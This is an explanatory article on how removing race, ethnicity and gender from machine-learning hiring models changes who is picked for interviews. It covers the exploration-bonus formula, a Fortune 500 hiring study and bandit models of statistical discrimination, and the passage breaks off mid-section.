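# Removing race and gender from machine-learning selection: how it changes who is chosen for a closer look

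## What a selection model does, and what it means to blind it

A selection model is a statistical program that scores people to help an organisation decide who gets a closer look. Employers use such models to choose whom to interview. Lenders, universities and hospitals face a similar choice when they have more borrowers, students or patients than their staff can examine individually. Blinding a selection model means withholding protected attributes from it, such as race, ethnicity and gender, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Deleting these attributes from the data is quick, but working out who gains and who loses takes much longer, because the remaining variables carry some of the same information and the model weighs them differently after the deletion.

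### From file to score to cut-off

In *Hiring as Exploration*, for example, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. An opening drew about 200 applications, and human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the first screening, based on their résumés alone. The researchers then built models from the company's records to see whom a model would have picked instead.

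Before a model can score an application, someone has to turn it into columns of numbers. A recruiter at this firm could see whether a candidate went to the University of Wisconsin or the University of Michigan. The models received less specific information: the institution's rank, the type of degree, the field of study, and the part of the world where the candidate studied. Other columns recorded internships, earlier work at a Fortune 500 company, whether an employee had referred the candidate, and how many times the candidate had applied. Self-reported race or ethnicity and gender were also columns.

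The model then needs training data from past cases whose outcome the organisation already knows. The outcome the model learns to predict is called the label. Li and colleagues chose as their label whether the firm hired an applicant it had interviewed. Only 2,617 of the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017 got an interview, so only they had a label to learn from. Training finds the weights on the columns that best reproduce the known labels. Applying those weights to a new applicant gives the predicted score, here an estimate of the chance that the firm would hire this person if it interviewed them.

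These scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In pairs of interviewed applicants where the firm hired one and not the other, the basic model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model also picks up anything that happens to correlate with the label. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter for academic hiring, reports that sorting 300 synthetic CVs by their length in characters put every top-tier candidate at the top, because the program that generated the CVs had written longer ones for stronger candidates.

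Developers also have to choose the label. Some train on recruiters' past choices of whom to interview, or count everyone who was never interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both approaches because they confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They concede that even a hire reflects the discretion of managers, who may be biased.

The last part is the cut-off, the score or rank above which people are selected. It is usually set to fill the number of places available. In the hiring study, each model had to pick exactly as many people as the recruiters had interviewed that month. When the number of places is fixed, a change in the model that moves one person above the cut-off moves someone else below it.

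Newer systems use different methods but follow the same pattern. The screening system in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) gives each CV a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches a job description, ranks the CVs within their occupation and marks each as fit or not fit. Kulp (2026) reports in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* that Eightfold, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, scores candidates from zero to five. The procedure around the model also affects which applications advance. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) replaced a single automated judgement with an exchange between an employer's agent and a candidate's agent. The share of applications that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advanced rose from 33.3% to 39.3%, but some applications that had passed the single judgement now failed.

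What happens to candidates below the cut-off varies and is partly disputed. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates before any human looks at their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) examines 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce, and applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* argues for using the score to set the order in which people read applications and leaving the decisions to people.

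A supervised model selects people by their predicted score alone, as most commercial hiring tools appear to do. An exploring model adds an exploration bonus to this score, giving extra points to people unlike those in the training data so that the organisation can learn how such people turn out.

### Three operations that go by one name

An aware model receives protected attributes as inputs, and a blind model is the same model trained and run without them but with every other input kept. Computer scientists call the principle behind blinding "fairness through unawareness". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) uses a definition from Kusner and colleagues (2017), which requires that protected attributes not be used to build the score or choose the cut-off. An employer that computed scores without race but then set a separate cut-off for each racial group would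 therefore not meet the definition.

People use "blinding" for other procedures too, and those who argue about it sometimes mean different ones. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, offer a useful way to distinguish them. Writing about the risk scores that American criminal courts use, they split a model's work into an estimation step, which finds the weights from past cases, and a prediction step, which applies the weights to a new person.

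**Leaving the attribute out of both steps** produces a blind model and is common practice. Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used criminal-justice tools exclude race, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the same practice among developers of machine-learning systems in general. Li and colleagues blinded their exploring model this way, removing race, ethnicity and gender from both the prediction and the bonus but keeping variables such as geography that may correlate with them.

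**Using the attribute in training and withholding it when scoring.** Including race in training can help keep a model from using other inputs as stand-ins for race. Suppose that a past arrest predicts missed court dates, and that arrests are more common in one racial group. A model trained with race as an input can separate what the arrest itself predicts from what it predicts only by standing in for race. Yang and Dobbie then give everyone the same average value for race in the prediction step, so two people who differ only in race get the same score.

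Other methods also withhold the attribute at scoring, so a vendor can still say its model "does not see gender", but they use it in training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can go wrong. In their simulated data, an employer had hired purely on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. Hair length had no bearing on the job but was correlated with gender. The trained model brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by rewarding long hair. As a result, some short-haired women lost jobs that an unconstrained model would have given them, and some long-haired men gained jobs. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) found related behaviour in neural networks trained to equalise selection rates. The networks'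 last layers separated people by the protected attribute even though nobody supplied it at scoring.

A developer can also try to remove race and every variable that correlates with it. Yang and Dobbie doubt that anyone can do this properly, because nearly every available input correlates with race and a model without any of them would have little left to predict with. In practice, developers remove only some of these variables, and they follow no clear principle in choosing which. The Public Safety Assessment, a score for deciding on release before trial, leaves out education and neighbourhood, while COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses education, employment and residential stability. Both use criminal history, which probably correlates with race at least as much as education and neighbourhood do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) found that deleting gender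 and race did not make models more equitable. Deleting the strongly correlated variables too made every model tested on a standard income data set less accurate.

All three operations require a column to delete, but a system that reads the whole text of a CV receives the candidate's name unless someone removes it.

### Why organisations blind their models, and the usual objection

The legal reason for blinding rests on the distinction in American discrimination law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face selects groups at markedly different rates. European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Li and colleagues describe blinding as a way to prevent disparate treatment by controlling the model's inputs,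 whereas a quota controls its outputs. If two applicants' files differ only in race, a blind model has to give them the same score.

That guarantee is narrow. Legally, disparate treatment also includes intentional discrimination through a proxy, and Lipton and colleagues cite the literacy tests that once kept people from voting. Deleting the race column would not protect an employer that chose its inputs to exclude a group. Deletion also doesn't rule out disparate impact, which depends on the results.

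The other, practical reason is that many organisations do not have the data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's data-protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and American credit rules that require lenders to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex. People also decline to answer, including some job applicants who hide their gender when the other gender dominates the field. Wang and colleagues distinguish this situation from deliberate omission. The difference matters even if the model's inputs are the same, because a firm that holds the data but keeps it from the model can still count how many people of each race and gender the model selected, while a firm that never collected it has to guess.

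The objection to both reasons is that proxies remain. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Fagan (2025) gives the example of a lending model that ignores race but rejects people for having attended a particular high school, where attendance closely tracks race. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that a first name can reveal gender or ethnicity. Several weak clues can also combine to reveal an attribute that none would reveal alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) mention browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender. They measure the strength of the proxies in a data set by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from everything else. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that scholars who disagree about most of algorithmic fairness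 agree that blinding alone will not prevent discriminatory effects. It adds that discarding the data makes bias harder to detect and in some cases could make it worse.

The objection that blinding does nothing conflicts with the objection that it makes things worse. If the remaining columns revealed race perfectly, a sufficiently flexible model could rebuild the missing column and reproduce any decision an aware model would make, as Lipton and colleagues show. Blinding would then change nobody's outcome. It can do harm or good only to the extent that the proxies are imperfect and the model loses information. The effect of blinding therefore depends on how much information about the attribute survives the deletion and on what the aware model was using the attribute for.

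### Measuring the effect

Group share is the percentage of the people selected who belong to a given group. The selection rate is the percentage of a group's own members who get selected. If 1,000 people, 100 of them from one minority group, apply for 50 interviews and the model picks 3 from that group, the group's share of the interviews is 6%. Its selection rate is 3%, against 5.2% for everyone else (47 out of 900). Researchers compare these rates by subtracting, which gives a gap of 2.2 percentage points, or by dividing, which gives a ratio of 0.57. With so few interviews, a small change in who is selected can change both figures a lot. Giving two of the other 47 interviews to minority applicants would make both selection rates 5%.

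The groups a study compares affect what it finds. Bommasani and Bana applied American employment-discrimination standards to each position in their data and found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. A study that compared only Black and White applicants, or put all minorities into one category, would miss some of this adverse impact.

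The remaining measure is the quality of the people selected. In hiring, this is usually the hiring yield, the percentage of interviewed applicants whom the firm eventually hires. It was about 10% at the company that Li and colleagues studied. When a model is tested on old records, the yield is partly an estimate, because researchers have to infer how people who were never interviewed would have done from similar people who were. The yield also measures success by the firm's own standards, not by how well anyone would have done the job.

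The number of places is fixed, so when one group's share of them falls, another's must rise. A blind model might bring the selection rates of different groups closer together or leave them about the same. It might also shift places from one group to another that nobody had in mind when they removed race or gender from the data.

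## How an exploration bonus is calculated, and what removing group data does to it

Only interviewed applicants have a label, so the training data includes many outcomes for the kinds of people the employer usually interviews and few for anyone else. If the model selects on predicted score alone, its next batch of training data will look much like the last. The exploration bonus is meant to break that loop, and it depends on how common a person's traits are in the training data. Deleting the race and gender columns can therefore change the bonus even if every predicted score stays the same.

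### Why an unfamiliar applicant can be worth interviewing

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines sees payouts only from the ones they play. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying another to see what it pays is exploration. A gambler who loses twice on a good machine and never goes back won't find out that it was good.

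In a contextual bandit problem, the decision-maker also has some information about each option before choosing. *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) traces the idea to clinical trials, where a doctor chooses between a standard and a new treatment knowing the patient's age and medical history. Its modern example is a website that has to decide whom to show a breaking news story to before many readers have had a chance to click on it.

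Hiring fits the same description. In Li and colleagues' model of the Fortune 500 firm, the options are to interview or not to interview, the information is the application file, and the payoff is a hire minus the cost of the interview. If the predicted score is too high, the firm interviews the person, sees the result and can correct the model, but a score that is too low stays uncorrected because the firm never interviews the person.

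A group can be harmed even when nobody is prejudiced against it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a "learning trap", a term from Che, Kim and Zhong, in which a society learns little about members of a disfavoured group because it rarely deals with them.

Exploring means accepting weaker expected results now in order to choose better later, so it makes sense only for an organisation that will face similar choices again. Researchers measure success by regret, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best option. Li and colleagues point out that a supervised model may do as well as or better than an exploring one when the training data are already rich and applicant quality is not changing. Exploration is more useful when the data are sparse or when the link between files and outcomes shifts over time.

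### The formula

The hiring study uses an upper-confidence-bound score. Instead of ranking people by the best estimate of their chances, it ranks them by an optimistic estimate, which lies further above the best estimate for people unlike those in the training data:

score = predicted score + α·B, where B = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of columns and x̄ is the list of averages, so x − x̄ is how far the applicant is from average on each column. V is the scatter matrix of the training data. Its diagonal entries are the sums of squared deviations in each column, and its other entries measure how much pairs of columns vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, V⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations where the training data vary little. B is therefore the applicant's distance from the average training case, weighted by α.

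With a single yes/no column, the formula simplifies to B² = 1/m − 1/n, where n is the number of training cases and m is the number that share the applicant's answer. Among 1,000 cases, B² is about 0.0001 for an answer shared by 900 cases and 0.099 for an answer shared by 10.

Applicants with a rare combination of traits also get a larger bonus, even when each trait is common. Suppose half of the 1,000 training cases have a quantitative degree, half have programming experience, and 99% have both or neither. An applicant with both gets a B of about 0.03, while one with only the degree gets about 0.32. The second figure is higher because only 10 training cases have one trait without the other, which is little evidence of each trait's separate effect.

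This distance is a sensible measure of uncertainty because Li, Lu and Zhou prove that, given enough data, the error in any file's estimated value is very likely to be at most a constant times the file's distance. (They measure the distance from zero instead of from the average.) Their guarantee on regret uses a value of α that grows with the number of columns and the number of decisions.

Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval would also multiply by the amount of random noise in the outcome, which is at most 0.5 for a yes/no outcome such as being hired. The printed formula therefore gives a bonus at least about twice as large as the interval would.

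How much the bonus counts relative to the predicted score also depends on the scale on which it is added, which is a design choice. Li, Lu and Zhou add it to the log-odds, before converting the estimate into a probability, whereas the hiring study's formula adds it to the probability itself. In the hiring study's formula, a bonus of 0.27 turns a predicted 10% chance of being hired into a score of 0.37. Added to the log-odds, the same bonus would raise the estimate only to about 13%.

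### What the group columns contribute

Blinding removes some columns of x and the matching rows and columns of V. The exact effect on B follows from ordinary matrix algebra.

Call the group columns g and all the other columns z. First, use the training data to predict g from z by linear regression. For each person, the residual r is the actual group value minus the predicted one. It measures how far the person's group departs from what the rest of the file would suggest. Then let S be the scatter matrix of these residuals across the training data. The standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks gives

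B²(aware) = B²(blind) + r′S⁻¹r

With one group column, the last term is the person's squared residual divided by the sum of everyone's squared residuals in the training data. This ratio cannot be negative, and the same holds for the last term with several group columns. **So, on the same training data, blinding can only lower a person's bonus or leave it unchanged.**

How much a person loses depends on r and S. If the other columns contain no information about group, B² falls by 1/m − 1/n for a member of a group with m training cases, so members of small groups lose most. Nobody loses anything if the other columns reveal group completely, because r is then zero for everyone.

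In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training cases, Black people make up 5% of the cases and Asian people 57%. One type of degree is common (90% of cases) and another is rare (10%). Education is unrelated to group, so their contributions to B² add together.

| Applicant | Group's part of B² | Degree's part of B² | B, aware model | B, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, common degree | 1/50 − 1/1,000 = 0.0190 | 1/900 − 1/1,000 = 0.0001 | 0.138 | 0.011 |
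| Asian, rare degree | 1/570 − 1/1,000 = 0.0008 | 1/100 − 1/1,000 = 0.0090 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

Both bonuses fall, but the Black applicant loses almost all of hers and the Asian applicant loses almost none of his, so his becomes the larger one. Suppose each has a predicted score of 0.10 and blinding doesn't change it, though in practice it might. With α at 1.96, her total score falls from 0.37 under the aware model to 0.12 under the blind model, while his stays at 0.29 after rounding. With a fixed number of interviews, he can gain a place even though his total score has fallen slightly.

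Blinding also widens the gap between these applicants within the same group. In the aware model, a Black applicant with the rare degree would have a B of 0.167, not far above the 0.138 of the Black applicant with the common degree. In the blind model, the figures are 0.095 and 0.011. The blind model still explores unusual careers and qualifications, but a Black applicant with an ordinary file gets almost no bonus.

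### Partial proxies concentrate the loss

Even when proxies reveal most of the group information, some members of the group can lose nearly all of their bonus. Suppose that 40 of the 50 Black people in the training data attended a historically Black university, that nobody else did, and that the model has a column for this. That column identifies those 40 people as Black even after blinding, so their B is 0.155 in both models, leaving degree type aside. The other 10 Black people have files that look like everyone else's, and blinding reduces their B from 0.315 to 0.006.

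The total loss hasn't changed. Across the training cases, the squared bonuses always add up to the number of independent columns, so deleting one independent group column always removes exactly one from the total, however well the other columns predict it. Better proxies leave that loss to fall on fewer people, the ones whose files don't fit the pattern for their group. Only when the prediction becomes perfect does the column stop being independent and the loss disappear. (Many practical versions add a small constant to the diagonal of V to keep the calculation stable, which also softens this sudden jump.)

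The prediction here is linear, meaning it uses a weighted sum of the columns. A more flexible program might predict race from a particular combination of school, region and job history that a weighted sum would miss. A blind model can therefore contain enough information to identify someone's race and still give that person a smaller bonus.

The same total also shows how much the two-trait example exaggerates the effect of deleting group data. Li and colleagues had 106 columns at the firm, and by their description roughly ten recorded race, ethnicity or gender. Deleting those columns removes about a tenth of the total squared bonus, whereas the group columns in the example accounted for at least half. Even in the aware model, Black and Hispanic applicants got only slightly larger bonuses on average. The bonus counts every column, so White and Asian applicants with varied education and work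 histories could get large ones too.

### The rise in Asian applicants' bonuses

Li and colleagues report that blinding lowered bonuses for Black and Hispanic applicants and raised them for Asian applicants. Their explanation is that the aware model gave Asian applicants smaller bonuses because they shared a very common trait, and that with this trait hidden, their less common education and work backgrounds made them stand out more.

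That cannot be literally right if the training data are identical. A common trait adds very little to B but never lowers it, so hiding the trait can't raise the bonus. The chart notes in the working-paper version suggest what happened. The chart plots coefficients from a regression of the change in bonus on applicants' demographics. A positive coefficient for Asian applicants means that their bonuses changed more favourably than other people's, which can happen when everyone's bonus falls and theirs falls least, as in the worked example.

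Some bonuses may also have actually risen, because the two models did not keep the same training data. Each model retrained after every round of 100 applicants, adding outcomes only for the people it had picked. The researchers also trained on random samples balanced so that half the cases were hires. After a few rounds, the aware and blind models had different versions of V, so the inequality no longer applied. The ranking depends on the relative change in bonuses, and the formula and the study agree on the direction of that change.

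### Was the lost bonus worth having?

The blind model treats a Black applicant with a common degree as a familiar case because its data include 900 people with that degree. This is a mistake only if the applicant's group helps predict the outcome once the other columns are known.

If the credential predicts the same outcomes in every group, those 900 cases show what to expect from her, and the aware model was using interviews to collect information it already had. If the credential predicts different outcomes in different groups, only 50 or so cases bear directly on hers. The blind model is then too confident in its estimate, and its data has no group column that could reveal the error.

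A second possible reason to value the bonus is that it brings more people from under-represented groups to interview. This is a side effect of the formula, which rewards rarity in the data, whatever its source, and would reward membership of a small, privileged group just as readily.

### How bonuses shrink

Each new training case adds to V, and a larger V makes distances smaller. If the training data grow fourfold with the same mix of people, every bonus halves.

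The mix usually changes, though, because the bonus affects who enters the data. A group's bonus shrinks as the organisation selects more of its members, but persists if it selects none. For example, the Black applicant with the common degree had a B of 0.138 in the aware model. If the next 1,000 training cases include 200 Black people, and degree types stay in proportion, a similar applicant's B falls to 0.060. If they include none, it stays at about 0.140.

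In the hiring study this happened more slowly than it would in live use, because the models could learn only from people the firm's recruiters had also picked. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre majors when the recruiters interviewed only five. The model learns from five outcomes instead of 50, so it stays more uncertain about theatre majors and picks more of them in the next round than it would in live use.

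To study longer-run effects, the researchers simulated outcomes for every applicant. In one simulation, the quality of Black applicants rose steadily through 2018, until the firm would have hired every Black applicant who arrived at the end of the year. The researchers then scored the same set of early-2019 applicants with the models from different dates in 2018.

At first the exploring model picked more Black applicants than it would have on predicted scores alone. As more Black applicants were successfully hired, their predicted scores rose. Eventually, selection on scores alone would have picked more Black applicants than the model did, because the bonus was now directing some interviews to other groups. By the end the bonuses were small, and the model picked Black applicants almost exclusively, based on their predicted scores. The supervised model reached the same point much more slowly,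 because it picked very few Black applicants at first and so gathered little data on the change.

Li and colleagues also simulated the opposite case, in which the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants fell. The exploring model's predicted scores for them dropped quickly, and it selected fewer of them, though it kept selecting a small number because they were still rare in the data. A quota would have kept the numbers up regardless. Diversity that comes from the bonus alone is therefore temporary unless the people selected do well enough to raise the predicted scores. In the firm's real data, the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic showed no clear decline over 16 months, but the period was short and the models had limited new outcomes to learn from.

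These simulations used group columns. A blind model could have picked up the same change only through whatever proxies it had.

### Temporary subsidies in Komiyama and Noda's model

The firm in the hiring study interviews thousands of people, so it benefits from its own experiments. A small employer that hires one person may not, because it bears the risk of choosing an unfamiliar candidate while later employers get most of the information. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, build a bandit model of this situation and ask what a government should do.

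In their model, many firms hire one after another, each taking one worker. Every firm sees its candidates' characteristics and the results of all earlier hires, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated skill. No firm is prejudiced. The two groups are equally skilled, and the same characteristics predict skill equally well in both, but the firms don't know this and estimate a separate formula for each group. Komiyama and Noda justify the separate formulas by noting that the same evidence can mean different things for different groups. They cite research that found systematic differences between recommendation letters for women and for men in academic medicine.

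If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the minority formula underestimates later minority candidates, so firms stop hiring from that group and get no new data to correct the formula. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

Whether minority candidates are permanently excluded depends heavily on how many candidates from each group a firm sees. When each firm sees one from each group, the exclusion ends without intervention, since sooner or later the majority candidate is weak enough for the minority candidate to get the job. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When several majority candidates compete with a single minority candidate, at least one of them nearly always looks good. The theorem requires the number of majority candidates to exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of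 firms, so ten are enough for 1,000 firms. Under that condition, the chance of permanent exclusion hardly falls as the market grows, and regret rises in proportion to the number of hires.

Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is for the government to pay firms the exploration bonus as a subsidy. For each worker it hires, a firm receives the difference between the optimistic estimate and the best estimate of that worker's skill. A firm that only wants the largest payoff will then choose the same worker an exploring model would. The payments shrink as data accumulate but never stop entirely. Komiyama and Noda think a permanent subsidy would be expensive, hard to defend politically and a burden to administer.

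The "hybrid mechanism" stops subsidizing a candidate once the uncertainty about that candidate is small compared with the ordinary spread of estimated skill within the group. By then, strong minority candidates stand out often enough for firms to hire them without a subsidy, and those hires keep supplying data. Regret still grows only with the square root of the number of hires. Total spending, which grows at that same rate under the permanent subsidy, stays nearly flat. In the paper's simulations, with ten majority and two minority candidates per round, the hybrid cost much less than the permanent subsidy and led to slightly better hires, probably because it avoided unnecessary exploration.

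They get a similar result for the Rooney Rule, a policy from American professional football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule ends the trap if interviews reveal enough new information. A permanent rule has a continuing downside, because it sometimes takes an interview from a stronger majority candidate. Dropping the rule after 100 rounds led to fairer hiring and lower regret than keeping it permanently.

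Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv in which the benefits of affirmative action did not last if it ended before people had changed their beliefs. Li and colleagues cite two studies of real employers. Miller found in 2017 that temporary affirmative action produced lasting gains in minority representation, and Whatley found similar results at firms that integrated after the First World War.

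The model's conclusion about blinding depends on the assumption that the groups are alike. If they are, a firm that ignored group and estimated one formula for everybody would avoid the trap and need no subsidy, because every majority hire would also teach it about minority candidates. If credentials mean different things in different groups, as Komiyama and Noda think they do in reality, a single formula would mostly reflect the majority and could remain inaccurate for the minority. Their proposed subsidy would then help, but calculating it and knowing when to end it require a separate record of outcomes for each group.

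## The hiring study: who was interviewed with and without demographic data

When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their exploring model, the combined Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the 9% share under the firm's recruiters. The White share fell from 33% to 23%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The rise in the Asian share is harder to explain. The researchers give two reasons for it, and both can be partly tested against their own figures.

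### The applications and the models

The firm received 258,527 applications between 2016 and 2019. Li and colleagues left out campus recruiting, where the firm meets students in person, as well as temporary jobs, duplicate applications and cancelled postings. That left 88,666 applications for permanent jobs. The firm interviewed 5.4% of these applicants, made offers to 1.1% and hired 0.6%.

The applicant pool was unusual. Asian people sent 58% of the applications, men sent two-thirds, and 69% of applicants had a graduate degree. Nearly a quarter had studied in India and another 7% in China. Black and Hispanic people sent 13% of the applications and got under 5% of the jobs.

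Each model received 106 inputs. Many came from splitting a single answer into a yes/no column for each possible value. Fields of study, for instance, came from a standard list of 43 majors. Seven columns recorded the region where someone had studied, and others marked American universities ranked in the top 25 or top 50, elite foreign universities and community colleges. Other inputs gave the type of job and its seniority. The firm's form treated Hispanic as an alternative to Black, White or Asian, so it is impossible to tell from the data how Black Hispanic applicants, for example, fared.

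The researchers trained the first version of each model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then applied the models to the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, when the recruiters held 2,275 interviews. Splitting the data by date matches how a firm would have to use such a model, learning from old applicants to choose among new ones.

The predicted score came from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns and converts the total into a probability. The supervised model's version used a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets many to exactly zero. A more flexible combination of models ranked applicants slightly better (67% of pairs in the right order instead of 64%), but the researchers kept the logistic regression because it is easier to inspect and matches the exploring model.

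### Who got the interviews

The table gives each group's share, in percent. Except for the blind model, all the models could see race, ethnicity and gender.

| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic | Black and Hispanic together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, 2018–19 | 58.2 | 28.5 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Picked by recruiters | 56.8 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Picked by supervised model | 55.5 | 40.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
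| Picked by exploring model | 42.6 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 24.3 |
| Picked by blind exploring model | 63.3 | 22.6 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Picked by supervised model with a quota | 57.7 | 23.7 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 18.6 |

The four groups' shares add up to 100%, although about 7% of applicants gave no race and another 2% chose some other category. The shares evidently exclude these people, so readers can't tell from them how blinding affected applicants who gave no race.

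Out of every 100 interviews, blinding the exploring model to demographic data moved about 10 from White applicants and 10 from Black and Hispanic applicants, nearly all of them to Asian applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants had fewer interviews to begin with, so they lost 42% of theirs, while White applicants lost 32%. In their introduction, Li and colleagues call the shift from White to Asian applicants the main difference between the aware and blind exploring models, although the shift from Black and Hispanic applicants was just as large.

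Whether removing demographic data made the outcome less equal depends on the comparison. A group's share of interviews divided by its share of applications is 1 when the group is interviewed in proportion to its applications. For the exploring model with demographic data, this ratio ranged from 0.73 for Asian applicants to 1.98 for Hispanic applicants. Without that data, it ranged from 0.79 for White applicants to 1.16 for Hispanic applicants, and was 1.01 for Black applicants. Black applicants had the lowest ratio and White applicants the highest under both the recruiters (0.55 to 1.19) and the supervised model (0.17 to 1.41).

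The blind exploring model came closer to proportional selection than the aware exploring model, the supervised model or the recruiters. This was largely luck, because nothing in the scoring formula pushes the ratios towards 1. With another pool of applicants, removing race and gender could have made selection less proportional. Removing them also changed which group did worst, from Asian applicants under the aware model to White applicants under the blind one.

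The study could support either model, depending on the goal. Someone who wants to make up for past exclusion would probably prefer the aware model, because it gave Black and Hispanic applicants far more interviews than their share of the applicant pool would predict, while someone who wants equal selection rates would prefer the blind one.

### Judging people the firm never interviewed

The firm recorded race and gender for nearly everyone who applied, so counting group shares is easy. Measuring quality is harder because, if a model picks someone whom the recruiters rejected, nobody knows whether the firm would have hired that person after an interview. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determined who has a label. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways, each with a different weakness.

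The outcome is known for all 2,275 people the firm interviewed in 2018 and 2019, so the researchers could check whether those with high scores did better. To compare the models with the recruiters, they trained another model to predict whom the recruiters would interview and used its output as a "human score".

They then took the top half of the interviewees by each score. The firm hired 17% of the people whom only the exploring model placed in the top half, and 6% of those whom only the human score placed there. The exploring and supervised models agreed more often, and where they disagreed, the firm hired 11% of the exploring model's choices and 8% of the supervised model's. Interviewees with higher human scores were slightly less likely to be hired.

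The obvious weakness is that everyone in this comparison had already passed the recruiters' screening. If recruiters are good at rejecting hopeless applicants but poor at ranking the rest, this method measures only their ranking.

The second method, inverse propensity weighting, uses interviewed people to stand in for similar people who weren't interviewed. It weights each interviewed person by one divided by the estimated chance that recruiters would interview someone with that file. Suppose a model picks 200 people. A hundred have files that recruiters rarely like, so only five were interviewed, and the firm hired one. Each of those five represents 20 people, so the one hire counts as 20. The other hundred have files that recruiters like, so 50 were interviewed, and the firm hired five. Each of those 50 represents two people, so the five hires count as 10. The model's estimated hiring yield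 is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Without the weights, it would be six out of 55, or 11%.

By this method, the supervised model had a hiring yield of 32% and the exploring model 27%, compared with the recruiters' actual 10%. The gap between the two models closed over the 16 months, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference at any point.

Such estimates can be fragile. In the example, the estimated yield would drop from 15% to 5% if the one hire among the five had not happened. Recruiters interviewed about one applicant in twenty, so many people must have large weights. The first of the method's two assumptions is that recruiters had some chance of interviewing every kind of person the model picks. Li and colleagues checked this for the supervised and exploring models and found no picks with an estimated chance at or near zero.

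The second assumption is that, among applicants with similar files, those the recruiters interviewed were no better than those they rejected. This is plausible because recruiters never met applicants at this stage and generally didn't see cover letters or the layout of a résumé. But they did see some details the models lacked, such as the name of the applicant's university.

The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random. Among the 54 recruiters who had each screened more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, after adjusting for the type of job. If recruiters could spot quality that wasn't recorded in the data, applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did no better. This supports the second assumption.

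Random assignment also identifies borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not. The firm hired an estimated 8.5% of borderline applicants with above-median scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with below-median scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that following either model in borderline cases would raise the hiring yield.

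The direction is consistent with the other two methods, but the evidence is weak. Based on the reported standard errors, the difference for the exploring model is about 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the difference for the supervised model is also within its margin of error. The effect on race is clearer for the supervised model. Black and Hispanic people made up 4% of borderline applicants with high scores from the supervised model and 14% of those with low scores.

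Together, the three methods provide good evidence that the models would have found more people the firm wanted to hire. The size of the increase is less certain, because the 27% and 32% come from the second method alone and depend on outcomes for a fairly small number of interviewed people who resembled the models' picks.

### What blinding did to the hiring yield

The researchers estimated the blind model's hiring yield only by inverse propensity weighting. They report that it was slightly lower than the yield of the exploring model that used demographic data, and that both were still well above the recruiters'.

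They suggest that two effects partly cancelled out. Without the group columns, the model predicted less accurately, which should lower the yield. But removing them also moved interviews towards Asian applicants, whom the firm hired at relatively high rates. If that is right, the small decline is specific to this firm. Yield could fall further at an employer where blinding moved interviews towards a group with lower hire rates, even with the same loss of predictive accuracy.

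### Testing the first explanation: a hidden common trait

The first explanation for the gain among Asian applicants is a change in exploration bonuses. Li and colleagues reported that, with race hidden, Asian applicants' education and work histories made them stand out more. Hiding a common trait can't by itself raise a bonus, so Asian applicants' bonuses may have fallen less than other people's. That relative advantage could still have won them interviews if it was large enough.

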